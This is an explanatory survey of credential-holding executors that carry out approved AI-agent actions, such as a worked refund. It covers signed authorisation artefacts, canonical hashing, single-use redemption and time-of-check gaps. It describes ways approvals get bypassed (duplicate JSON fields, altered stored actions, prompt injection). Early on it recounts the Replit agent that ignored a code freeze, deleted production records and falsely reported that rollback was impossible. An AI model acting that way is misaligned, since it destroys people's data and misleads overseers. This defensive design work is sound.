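# Least-privilege executors for AI agents: carrying out authorised actions exactly as approved, once, with minimal permissions

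## What an executor does and why it is kept separate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or issue a payment. The model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into a call to a bank, a cloud platform or a database, using a credential that the outside system will accept. An executor is a component that does only this job. It holds the credentials and contains no language model. Once a different component has authorised an action, the executor carries it out as approved. Researchers and engineers also use other names for much the same thing, including broker, gateway and runner.

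Giving the credentials to the agent is simpler than using a separate executor. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, uses a July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software, as a warning about this arrangement. On day nine of an eleven-day project, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a destructive migration against the live database, deleting records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, and the agent's credential gave it access to both the development and production databases. Controls that rely on prompt instructions also failed badly when Jing (2026) tested them in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*.

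Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach limits what a misled model can do. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising tool calls, puts the policy, the users' keys and the secrets on a separate host from the agent. An agent under an attacker's control therefore cannot forge an approval or rewrite its own rules, though it can still request harmful actions.

### The path of one refund

Suppose a customer asks for a refund in a support ticket, and the agent handling it concludes that the shop owes one. The agent writes a structured proposal that specifies the action (a refund), the charge (ch_81) and the amount (40 dollars). A policy engine, the component that decides whether a proposed action is allowed, checks the proposal against the shop's rules and may wait for a human to approve it. If the action is allowed, the executor receives an authorisation artefact, a signed record that this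 one action, with these arguments, may go ahead under stated conditions such as an expiry time. The executor checks the artefact, logs in to the payment provider under its own account and sends the request. The payment provider is the target service, the outside system that the action changes, and it is the only component that moves money.

Ordinary access control determines whether an account may issue refunds but, as *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues, not whether a particular refund should happen. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a component very close to the executor here. The broker takes a signed certificate, the concrete request, the current state of the target, and a description of the restrictions that the target platform can enforce. It returns a signed decision record if it refused before contacting the target, or a signed outcome record if it attempted the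 change, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The distinction helps when a customer complains, because a refusal and a failed attempt call for different next steps.

Even if the policy engine decides well, carrying out the action can go wrong. Someone may change the amount to 400 dollars or name another charge after approval. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a later design by the same two authors, calls this parameter substitution. A human colleague may have refunded the customer in the hour since approval. If the request lacks a currency, convenience code may fill one in. The executor may treat approval for one charge as approval for the customer's whole order. Its account at the payment provider may also permit transfers to any bank account, so that a bug in the refund code exposes far more than refunds. Two copies of the executor may accept the same artefact at the same time. The connection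 may drop after the provider has received the request, leaving the executor unable to tell whether the customer has the money. A retry may then pay the customer twice, and a loop of retries may pay many times. If the executor kept no record, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Whether a retry causes a problem depends on whether the operation is idempotent, which means it has the same effect whether software carries it out once or several times. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but paying out 40 dollars is not, unless the payment provider can recognise the second request as a repeat of the first. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu) points out that an idempotent operation can still be harmful. Deleting a customer's account twice has the same result as deleting it once, but even a single deletion may be disastrous.

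### The other meaning of "executor"

Much of the literature on agents uses "executor" differently, to mean the part of a planner–executor agent that works through the steps another component has planned. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), the executor "is an LLM Agent". Given the step of opening a software project's list of contributors, for example, it reads the web page's code and chooses what to click. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a common pattern in LangChain, a library for building agents, where the executor is a ReAct agent, a model that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. However, *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) allows a plan executor to be either a separate language model or an ordinary program.

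A planner's language-model executor belongs entirely to the agent. If it selects a refund of ch_81, that is only a proposal, which must pass the policy engine before the credential-holding executor carries it out. One system can contain both executors, but problems arise when a team gives the language-model executor the production credentials because the diagram already labels it "executor".

### Older ideas behind the design

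Almost none of this is new. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protected subsystems, which guard something on behalf of others. Each is a collection of procedures and data whose internals other programs can reach only through designated entry points. An executor is a protected subsystem that guards a set of credentials. The first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, also lists eight design principles, three of which matter most here.

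Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They add that fewer programs need auditing when someone investigates how a privilege was misused. For the refund, the principle means using an account at the payment provider that can issue refunds and do little else.

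Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a rule that grants access tends to block a legitimate request and someone soon complains, while an error in a rule that denies access tends to let something through unnoticed. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, a reference implementation from 2026, uses both kinds of rule. Its policy denies everything by default and accepts only infrastructure plans whose hash is on a register. It then blocks destructive plans by looking for file names that end in "-destroy.plan". A destructive plan named "cleanup.plan" would pass that check, and only the register could stop it.

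Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. This is the hardest of the three to achieve because it concerns every route to the target, not just the executor. Even a perfect executor gives little protection if the agent also has a shell with the payment provider's key in an environment variable. He and Yu list the routes that a deployment has to find and close: direct programming interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, subagents, administrative clients and inherited tokens. Their own evidence on this point is thin. In testing *KedgeFlow*, they tried three direct routes to a mock target on one machine, and all three failed, but they say this does not establish coverage of every client able to make changes. Whether mediation is complete depends on the installation, so no paper can establish it in advance.

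Splitting decision from execution applies another principle from the same list, separation of privilege, which holds that two keys are safer than one. An attacker who steals the signing key can produce artefacts but cannot log in to the payment provider, and an uncompromised executor that holds the provider's credential does nothing without an artefact. The benefit shrinks if decision and execution run in one process, and it disappears if an attacker takes over the executor.

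*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a different danger through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write files there to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost. Each piece of code had worked as intended. Hardy concludes that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each write.

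An executor is inherently a deputy, because it uses a strong credential at the request of an agent that has none. If the agent can name any charge it likes, the payment provider will accept the executor's valid login and pay the refund. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket. It both identifies an object and authorises access to it. An authorisation artefact partly borrows this idea, since the record that permits the refund also names ch_81. But the executor still logs in with an ordinary account, which can probably refund other charges too. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the combined disadvantages than of the advantages. The executor therefore needs both a narrow account and a check of every argument against the artefact.

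The last borrowed idea comes from networking. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000), which deals with routers that reserve bandwidth, separates the policy decision point, which makes policy decisions, from the policy enforcement point, which applies them. The enforcement point sends a request to the decision point and must apply the answer. The two may share a machine, so the split is one of responsibility. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute's guidance on zero-trust networks, keeps both terms and places the policy engine inside the decision point. An executor is an unusual enforcement point. A typical one opens or closes a path between the requester and the resource, whereas an executor makes the call itself and passes back the result, without ever opening a path.

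Separating approval from execution creates a risk that what runs differs from what was approved. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a decision to allow an action does not by itself make execution depend on that decision or follow it faithfully. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats expressing an authorisation and preserving it during execution as separate obligations. For example, a mail service can validate a credential correctly and still lack the approved policy's limits on recipients and content. The InfoQ code has a similar gap. Its policy engine approves the hash of a particular plan, but its runner, as printed, reads the approved job and then applies whatever is in the infrastructure directory, without using anything from the job. Although the code includes every component in the architecture diagram, the approval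 controls only whether something runs. The author offers the code as a demonstration and acknowledges that the hashes are not bound to what the runner executes.

### Duties and prohibitions

Put together, these ideas give the executor a short job description. It must:

- verify the authorisation artefact before it contacts the target service;
- carry out the approved action, with the approved arguments, once;
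- use a narrow identity for each kind of action;
- record what it attempted and what it learned of the result.

It must not:

- remake the policy decision;
- infer arguments that the request leaves out;
- act more widely than the approval covers;
- retry destructive operations without limit.

No single document sets out all of these rules, so this list combines several sources. Least privilege and mediation come from the security literature of the 1970s. The rule against remaking the decision comes from the separation of decision and enforcement points, and the rules on repetition come from distributed-systems engineering. Work on agents from 2025 and 2026 combines these ideas. Jing, Fatmi, and He and Yu each describe an execution component that rechecks a credential tied to an exact action. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on the same older ideas and mostly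 test their own prototypes, and Fatmi works for the company that develops Faramesh. The stronger reason for each rule is the failure it prevents.

### Why the executor should be ordinary code

Using a language model as the executor would bring back the problem that the executor exists to contain, even though a model could in principle read the artefact and the request, judge whether they match, and make the call. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, explains that instructions and data reach a model in one stream of tokens, so nothing inside the model's own generation can keep untrusted text from steering it. A sentence planted in the support ticket could then steer the executor as it steered the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls language models "inherently confusable", which makes them a new form of Hardy's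 confused deputy, and recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents by having the surrounding program treat each tool call as an untrusted request and look up the authority for it in storage outside the conversation.

An LLM executor may also fail to follow its instructions when no attacker is involved. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that giving a generic ReAct executor a structured plan does not guarantee that it will keep to that structure. The study measured success at tasks such as web navigation and software repair, so it is only indirect evidence about refunds. But an executor is useful only if it does exactly what the artefact states, so a mechanism that departs from its instructions is poorly suited to the role.

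Ordinary code is also easier to inspect than a model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism is that protection software should be small and simple. Normal use never exercises improper access paths, so flaws there stay hidden until someone reads the code line by line. Jing's entire governance layer, including the executor, is 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file of 17 rules. A person can read all of it in a day or two.

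Deterministic code can still be wrong, and it can still carry out a bad decision. The InfoQ runner is deterministic and would apply the wrong plan every time. When He and Yu deliberately gave *KedgeFlow* a permissive policy, an undesirable action received valid authority and was carried out exactly as approved.

A more serious objection is that fixed code cannot handle work that needs interpretation at the last moment. *Plan-and-Act* deliberately leaves its executor some flexibility, because a plan written in advance cannot specify which element to click on an unseen web page. The executor described here suits actions that a program can state completely beforehand as an operation with typed arguments, such as a refund. It is mostly unsuited to operating a supplier's website through a browser. To do such work safely, a team has to find a programming interface for the whole task or for the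 consequential step, the final "confirm payment".

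## Checking the proof of authorisation

The executor receives the refund request and an authorisation artefact. It does not receive the support ticket and cannot determine whether the shop owes the money. It can only check that the policy engine approved this exact request for this executor to carry out, that the approval is recent enough, and that it has not already been used. Each check depends on something in the artefact.

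### What the artefact contains

| Field | In the refund's artefact | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | refund | An approval for a refund also covers a payout with the same arguments |
| Full arguments, or their digest | charge ch_81, 4000 US cents | Someone changes the amount or the charge after approval |
| Target | the shop's live account at the payment provider | A request approved for the test account runs against the live one |
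| Intended executor, or "audience" | the refund executor | A second executor, with its own list of used artefacts, accepts the same one again |
| Policy version | version 12 of the refund rules | An approval under the old rules outlives a change to them |
| Expiry | ten minutes after approval | Someone finds the artefact next month and uses it |
| Unique identifier | a long random string | The executor cannot tell a second use from a second approval |
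| Signature | made with the policy engine's private key | The agent writes its own approval |

A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The usual function, SHA-256, turns input of any length into 256 bits, and these designs rely on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same digest. An artefact that holds only a digest is short and keeps customer details out of logs. But nobody can read from it what the policy engine approved, so the arguments have to be sent separately.

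Tying an approval to particular values is older than AI agents. European payment rules from 2018 require the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this as the template for agent approvals and extends it from two values to the whole action. Its token holds a digest, an audience, an expiry time and an identifier, all under one signature.

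Other designs use different lists. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft and so a work in progress, adds a reference to the policy to the signed part of the approval. The design in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also records the user, the session, the task and the version of the tool's schema, which is the formal description of its arguments. The schema version matters because a refund tool could change its "amount" field from dollars to cents between approval and execution. The arguments would then be identical, but the payment would be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

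Anyone, including the agent, can compute the SHA-256 digest of a refund request, so a matching digest is no evidence that anybody approved the request. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions at the point of execution, therefore uses three objects. A fingerprint commits to the action. A second hash commits to the larger authorisation, including its holder, policy references and validity period. A signature over that second hash identifies the issuer.

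### From request to redemption

Suppose the refund request arrives as JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"operation": "refund", "target": "shop-live",
 "charge": "ch_81", "amount": 4000, "currency": "usd"}
```

The executor then works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. Parse the request and refuse it if it is malformed.
2. Rewrite it in canonical form, a single fixed way of writing a request.
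3. Compute the digest of the canonical form.
4. Compare that digest with the one in the artefact.
5. Check the artefact's signature against the policy engine's public key.
6. Check that the artefact names this executor, carries the current policy version and has not expired.
7. Redeem the artefact, which means accepting it and marking it as used in one indivisible step.

Only then does it contact the payment provider. For step 2, several of these designs use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that sorts the field names, removes optional spacing and fixes how numbers are written. The refund becomes:

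```
{"amount":4000,"charge":"ch_81","currency":"usd","operation":"refund","target":"shop-live"}
```

The policy engine computed its digest from the same line of text, so the two digests match and the refund goes ahead.

If someone changes the amount to 400 dollars after approval, the canonical form contains 40000 instead of 4000. This produces an unrelated digest, so step 4 fails. If the attacker also puts the new digest in the artefact, step 5 fails because the signature covers the digest. The attacker could also sign the altered artefact with a fresh key and attach the matching public key, but this works only against an executor that trusts whatever key comes with the artefact. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) prevents this by requiring the verifier to choose the key from its own configuration and to refuse everything if it has no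 trusted keys configured.

A reduction to 30 dollars fails in the same way, even though it would save the shop ten dollars. *ZeroGate* explicitly requires a new pass even for a smaller payload if its fingerprint changes. An executor that accepted smaller payloads would need rules about which changes are harmless, and would then be making policy.

Steps 3 to 6 can run in any order, since the request has to pass all of them, but redemption has to come last. If the executor marked the artefact as used before comparing digests, anyone able to submit an invalid request with a valid artefact could block the customer's legitimate refund.

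Fatmi builds this check into Faramesh, the system introduced earlier for controlling agents' actions. Faramesh issues a permit bound to the hash of the canonical action, and its executors must reject any call without one. In tests on a single workstation, Fatmi tried calling tools directly, reaching them through a different client library, and presenting old permits with new requests. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts. Permits issued under an outdated policy version also failed in all 50,000 attempts.

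The tests used executors that Fatmi had built to enforce the rule, so they mainly confirm that the check works where a team installs it. Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, which is hard to reconcile with the zeros. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, so 0.9987 would mean that 13 in every 10,000 attempts did so. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate probes that never receive permits, so the metric probably counts refused attempts as well, which does not match the definition.

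The paper is also inconsistent about how much the executor's check matters. Its interface description makes the check mandatory, while its implementation notes treat it as an extra layer, on the grounds that a system can withhold credentials until it has permitted an action. An executor with a standing login at the payment provider lacks that protection, so the check is essential for it.

### Where canonical forms go wrong

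A digest depends on a request's bytes, but the shop cares about its effect, so canonicalisation must give two requests the same digest exactly when they have the same effect. If two requests with the same effect get different digests, the executor refuses a legitimate refund. If two requests with different effects get the same digest, an approval for one also covers the other, which is the more dangerous failure for this check. The first failure also becomes dangerous when a system relies on digests to recognise repeats, because the system then treats a slightly reworded repeat as a new action.

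Xu and colleagues measured both on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. With canonicalisation rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, and no two different calls collided. They stress that writing data in a fixed order does not by itself capture what the data means. A standard such as the JSON scheme can establish that two differently spaced requests are equal, but not that "prod" and "production" are the same environment.

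The first problem is that programs may write the same number differently. Forty can appear as 40, 40.0 or 4e1, and languages differ in how they print fractions. Kodathala and colleagues examined Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which prints fractions in Python's style instead of the standard's. Three of their five sample values would have produced different digests in a checker written in another language. That error only causes refusals, but an operator who sees enough baffling refusals may be tempted to switch the check off.

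Schrock avoids fractions by writing each amount as a whole number with an explicit unit and scale. The value is that number divided by 10 to the power of the scale, so the refund of 40.00 US dollars is written as 4000 at scale 2. The draft forbids software to guess the scale from how people usually display a currency. It also caps amounts at 9,007,199,254,740,991, or 2^53 − 1, because many JSON parsers store numbers in a format that cannot represent every whole number above that limit, so two different amounts could be read as the same one.

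Duplicate fields are nastier. A request can contain the amount twice:

```
{"charge":"ch_81","amount":4000,"amount":40000}
```

When an object contains duplicate names, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. If the checking code reads 4000 cents and the payment library reads 40000, the digest matches but the customer receives 400 dollars instead of 40. Schrock requires the verifier to reject any object with duplicate names, which is safer than choosing one of the values.

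Omitted defaults cause a similar problem. If the request has no currency and both sides compute the digest without one, the digests match. The payment library may fill in the account's default currency after the check, and nobody has approved that value. Fatmi has the canonicaliser resolve defaults before hashing, which works if the policy engine and the executor run the same version of the code. Wu and colleagues are stricter and require every parameter that matters to have one fixed value before the policy engine decides.

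Unknown fields need a rule as well. In Fatmi's worked trace, three versions of an email request lead to the same canonical form, although one has an extra space after the body text and an empty "meta" field. Dropping a trailing space is harmless in an email but changes the meaning of a password or file name. If the executor checks the canonical form but sends the original, whatever the canonicaliser dropped goes out unchecked. Kodathala and colleagues instead use closed schemas, so their gateway rejects any call with an argument outside the schema. The gateway also normalises arguments by type, lower-casing email addresses, making file paths absolute, and handling shell commands as lists of separate arguments.

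The fields must also be joined unambiguously before hashing. If the text to be hashed is just the charge ID followed by the amount in cents, a 40-dollar refund of charge ch_81 and a 140-dollar refund of charge ch_8 both produce "ch_814000", so an approval for one would also match the other. Hashing a canonical JSON object, with its field names and punctuation, removes the ambiguity, and Kodathala and colleagues do this for the data that the approver's phone signs.

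### Using an artefact only once

A signature still verifies after it has been used, and the signed artefact is easy to copy. The unique identifier makes repeats recognisable, but Wu and colleagues point out that it does not prevent them by itself. Two copies of the executor can look up the same identifier at the same moment, both find it unused, and both make the payment.

The remedy is to combine the check and the update. The executor sends a shared database a single update that sets the artefact's state to "consumed" only if the identifier matches and the state is still "issued". The database applies updates to the same row one at a time and returns the number of rows changed. If two executors try to redeem the same artefact, the first receives a count of one and continues, while the second receives zero and stops. The update can also require that the expiry time has not passed, which closes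 the small gap between checking the expiry time and redeeming the artefact.

Wu and colleagues work this out in most detail in EBL-Core, a specification with a small reference program. It separates decision records from grants. A decision record, which they call an Execution Release Contract, carries no authority but commits to everything behind a decision: the action, the policy versions, the evidence, the time, the outcome and the reasoning. A grant is the authority to act, and the system can issue one only from a verified record of a decision to allow. The system also records refusals, but it cannot issue grants from them. One file may hold both a record and a grant as long as their roles stay distinct. A shop can therefore send its decision records to an auditor without also sending the power to issue refunds.

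A grant begins as issued and can move to one of three final states:

- consumed, when an executor redeems it;
- expired, when its time runs out;
- revoked, when someone withdraws it.

Once a grant leaves the issued state, it cannot return to it. If an operator revokes a grant just as an executor redeems it, the outcome depends on which change the store applies first.

The worked example is a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, to a recipient called beneficiary-alice. Changing the recipient to beneficiary-bob changes the action's identity, so the existing grant no longer matches. Presenting the grant after the approval evidence has expired also fails. In 100 trials of the race between executors, 32 requests tried to redeem one grant at the same time, and each trial produced exactly one successful redemption and one effect. In another 100 trials, a revocation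 raced a redemption, and no effect followed a revocation. The program also gave the expected result on all 34 fixed test cases and all 15 checks of altered or reused records.

These results show that the rules are consistent enough to run, but they are weak evidence about a deployed system. The grant store was a structure in one program's memory, protected by a lock that cannot coordinate executors on separate machines or survive a restart. The tests covered one type of financial transfer. The component that decides and the component that verifies share their canonicalisation and hashing code, so the comparison would miss a mistake in that code. The authors state most of these limits, and add that the tests cannot show whether every route to the money requires a grant.

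A more basic difficulty is making the effect part of the same indivisible step as the final checks and the consumption of the grant, as Wu and colleagues require. Their program uses one lock for all three. But a payment provider runs on another company's computer, and Xu and colleagues observe that the executor's records and an outside tool generally cannot share a transaction. The design by Xu and colleagues marks the authorisation as "prepared" before the call and as "committed" once the tool has confirmed it. If a crash happens between those two steps, nobody can redeem the authorisation again, and the payment may or may not have happened.

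Fatmi has the store mark the action's hash as used. In a test with a million duplicate requests and 64 parallel workers, no action ran twice. But suppose the shop approves two separate 20-dollar refunds on the same charge, one for each broken cup. If the requests contain nothing else, their hashes are identical and the executor blocks the second. Faramesh lets a policy permit repeats of chosen actions, but permitting them for refunds would also let accidental duplicates through.

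Tracking each artefact by a unique identifier solves that problem but can let one approval authorise the same action twice. If the agent gets no response to a refund request, it may ask again, and the policy engine may issue a second artefact with a new identifier for the same approval. Both are genuine and unused. An earlier protocol with single-use grants allowed this in all 282 workflows that Xu and colleagues tested. Their remedy is to track the combination of the action and the event that approved it. Asking again under the same confirmation returns the existing record, while a second confirmation from the user creates a new one. This prevented the duplicates in every workflow. An ordinary server-side ledger holding the same information worked equally well, so the protection comes from the issuer's records and doesn't depend on the token's format.

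### Checking the object that actually runs

A request can pass all of these checks and the executor can still send the wrong refund if it checks one object and runs another. Suppose the executor verifies the request, puts a job number in a queue, and leaves the payment to a worker process, which looks up the job in a database and sends the refund recorded there. Anyone who can edit the database row between the check and the payment can change a 40-dollar refund to 400 dollars. The digest and signature were valid, but only for the request the executor checked, which the worker never used. The InfoQ runner from the previous section has the simplest form of this fault.

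Agent software is prone to this because an approved action often waits for a person. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs save the action, reload it, rebuild its arguments from a conversation transcript or look it up again in storage. Each step can select a different value while the approval number and tool name stay the same. One version of Lobster, a program that pauses workflows for approval, checked a workflow and then read the file again before running a shell command, so a change made after the check reached the command. The same change had no effect on a version that inspected the same fields but ran the copy it had checked. The attack requires someone who can write to the workflow file during the pause.

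The authors conclude that a check protects an action only if the program either runs the exact copy it checked, with nothing able to alter that copy, or checks the complete final action and uses it in one uninterrupted step. To test this, they modelled four kinds of path from approval to execution and applied seven possible repairs to each. They predicted from their analysis which of the 28 combinations would be safe, and all 28 predictions were right when a separate program tried them. An uninterrupted final check stopped every substitution on all four paths, but the same check failed on all four when there was a gap between the check and the use of the action. Protecting only the first object that the program reloaded worked on the two simpler paths but failed on the two where a later step rebuilt the action again.

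The researchers also installed five repairs in copies of released software. The repairs prevented all 60 altered actions, rejecting 55 and running the original approved action in the other five. Partial repairs were less successful. In a tool called PromptSpeak, binding the approval to the target alone let altered content through in all five attempts, while binding it to all the arguments blocked the altered content. AI SDK, a software development kit, blocked every altered action once the researchers had configured its documented secret key, but still accepted an exact replay of a signed action in all five attempts. Preventing a second use requires redemption, since a digest protects only the action's content.

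The perfect scores don't show how common the fault is, because the 28 combinations come from four models that the authors wrote themselves, and they chose the released programs deliberately. The approvals were simulated, and the programs' maintainers have not confirmed the repairs. The analysis also depends on people describing the software correctly. When the authors deliberately introduced errors into six descriptions, the analysis classified an unsafe repair as safe in three cases. Still, little statistical evidence is needed to show that a check on one copy of a request cannot constrain what happens to another.

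For the refund, the simplest design is to parse the request once, keep the canonical version in a form that no other code can modify, and build the call to the payment provider from that version. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway stores the action when the agent first proposes it and runs the stored version after approval. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. But the gateway has to protect its store of pending actions, because anyone who can change the store can change an approved refund.

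### What a valid artefact leaves open

Suppose the customer wrote ch_18 in the ticket but the agent proposed a refund of ch_81. The policy engine allows the refund because the charge is real and the amount is ordinary. The artefact is genuine and every check passes, so the wrong customer receives 40 dollars, once and as approved. Wu and colleagues give a similar example of a payment whose recipient came from a misreading of the request. Their system would detect if someone swapped the recipient later, but it could not detect that the original choice was wrong unless a policy or a piece of evidence contained the right one.

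Human approval only partly closes this gap, because a person can approve a harmful action even when it is described accurately. Kodathala and colleagues say their system cannot prevent this. Errors in the information the policy engine relies on can also let harmful actions through. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action, compared with none when the labels were correct. Authentication protected the labels from tampering but did not check whether they were true.

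In Schrock's draft, a successful check of the signed document returns "verified", never "authorized", because the check does not establish that a proposed action is within scope or that any budget remains. Schrock also states that authorisation does not imply that an action was safe or lawful.

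## Leaving the policy decision alone while checking that it still holds

The refund's artefact is genuine and unused, but it records a decision made several minutes ago. Since then, a manager may have withdrawn the approval, or a colleague may have refunded the customer by hand. The executor could pay anyway, because the artefact permits it, or it could run the shop's refund rules again and make a new decision. Designers of agent systems disagree about how much of the decision the executor should redo.

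### The case against a second decision

An executor that re-evaluates policy usually has less information than the policy engine had. The policy engine could read the ticket, the customer's history and the agent's earlier actions, while the executor has only a charge, an amount and an artefact. If the shop refuses refunds to anyone who has had three in the past month, an executor without that history cannot apply the rule.

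Tallam (2026) bases the design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* on this point. A "reasoning plane" makes every policy decision, with access to the agent's plan, the session state, earlier decisions, and the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision through firewalls, short-lived credentials, device checks and data filters. Tallam contrasts this with the usual arrangement, where each of the four has its own policy engine. With separate engines, an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider may pass the check at every step, even though the sequence leaks the document's contents.

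Two evaluators can also disagree. If the shop lowers its refund limit from 50 dollars to 30 and updates the policy engine first, the policy engine will refuse a 40-dollar refund that an executor with the old rules would approve. If a refund needs approval from both, the executor can only add refusals. If approval from either is enough, the executor can overturn the policy engine's refusal.

Fallback code can introduce the either-one rule by accident. Suppose the artefact is missing, so the executor consults its own copy of the rules, finds that refunds under 50 dollars are allowed, and pays. The artefact may be missing because the policy engine denied the refund. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft about the last check before a tool runs, forbids treating a failure to establish current authority as permission to run the tool.

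Tallam shows only that several evaluators with partial context cannot replace one with full context. Adding an evaluator that can only refuse does little harm beyond some needless refusals and a second set of rules to maintain. Tallam objects to a different component making the decision, not to the decision being made late. The reasoning plane is itself present at seven points in the agent's loop, including the moment when a call leaves the system, and it can pause a call there to re-evaluate it. This is mainly a position paper. Tallam argues for the correctness properties informally, and the tests cover the core of the policy engine without a live agent.

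*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single evaluator, but runs the full policy immediately before every action. Its monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of which messages, tool results and approvals may have influenced which later events. FORGE can therefore allow an email whose text depends only on a public document, but block the same call if the text depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Any rule that denies an action overrides the rules that allow it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, FORGE was about as secure as a defence that tracks information flow and preserved substantially more of the agent's usefulness.

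This design shortens the gap between decision and action by moving the policy engine next to the executor. Its guarantee depends on the monitor receiving every relevant fact. If a colleague issues a refund by hand in the payment provider's dashboard, the graph won't include it unless someone has connected the two systems.

### What can change between approval and action

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. In the classic Unix case, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one, so the program writes to a file it never checked. Agents make the gap between check and use much longer, because a model may take seconds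 to plan and a human approver may take hours.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early measurement of the problem in agents. They started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed the attack tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task. If an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed, they labelled the task vulnerable. By this standard 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The authors tried three defences with GPT-4o as the main model:

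- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's actual plans.
- Fusing two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the time available to an attacker fell by 95%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable. A monitor that catches 14% of vulnerable plans would flag about 12% of all runs, so the 12% may be the share of runs it flagged. "Vulnerable" here means that a change at the wrong moment could cause harm, and the study did not measure how often such changes happen. The monitor worked from descriptions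 of the tools, so it never compared the current calendar with the one the agent had read.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did make that kind of comparison for agents that operate web browsers. In one test, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars. The page shows 500 dollars while the model is planning, then changes to 700 before the click. All ten agents in the study failed when a price or similar value changed this way, and a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference.

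A monitor was then added to one of the agents to record changes to the page during planning. Just before acting, the software checked this record and stopped if it found any changes. The agent failed in all 14 test cases without the monitor, but in none with it, over ten runs of each case. The check involves no judgement about whether the ticket is worth buying. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, though this is much shorter than the roughly ten seconds of planning. A harmless change, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent.

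### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the most detailed account of what such a check should cover when an action depends on an approval. The "commit" is the moment when an effect becomes durable, and the "sink" is the component that makes it so. Under commit-time authorisation, the sink applies an effect only if at least one complete justification for it is valid at that moment. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

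| Evidence | What has to be true at commit | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names this exact effect | The manager's approval still stands |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The charge has not changed since the manager looked at it |
| Dependency | Steps that had to come first are complete | The warehouse has booked in the returned cup |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | Charge ch_81, 4000 US cents |
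| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled this support workflow |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three apply where the policy declares them. Different services often own these facts, which makes a subtle mistake possible.

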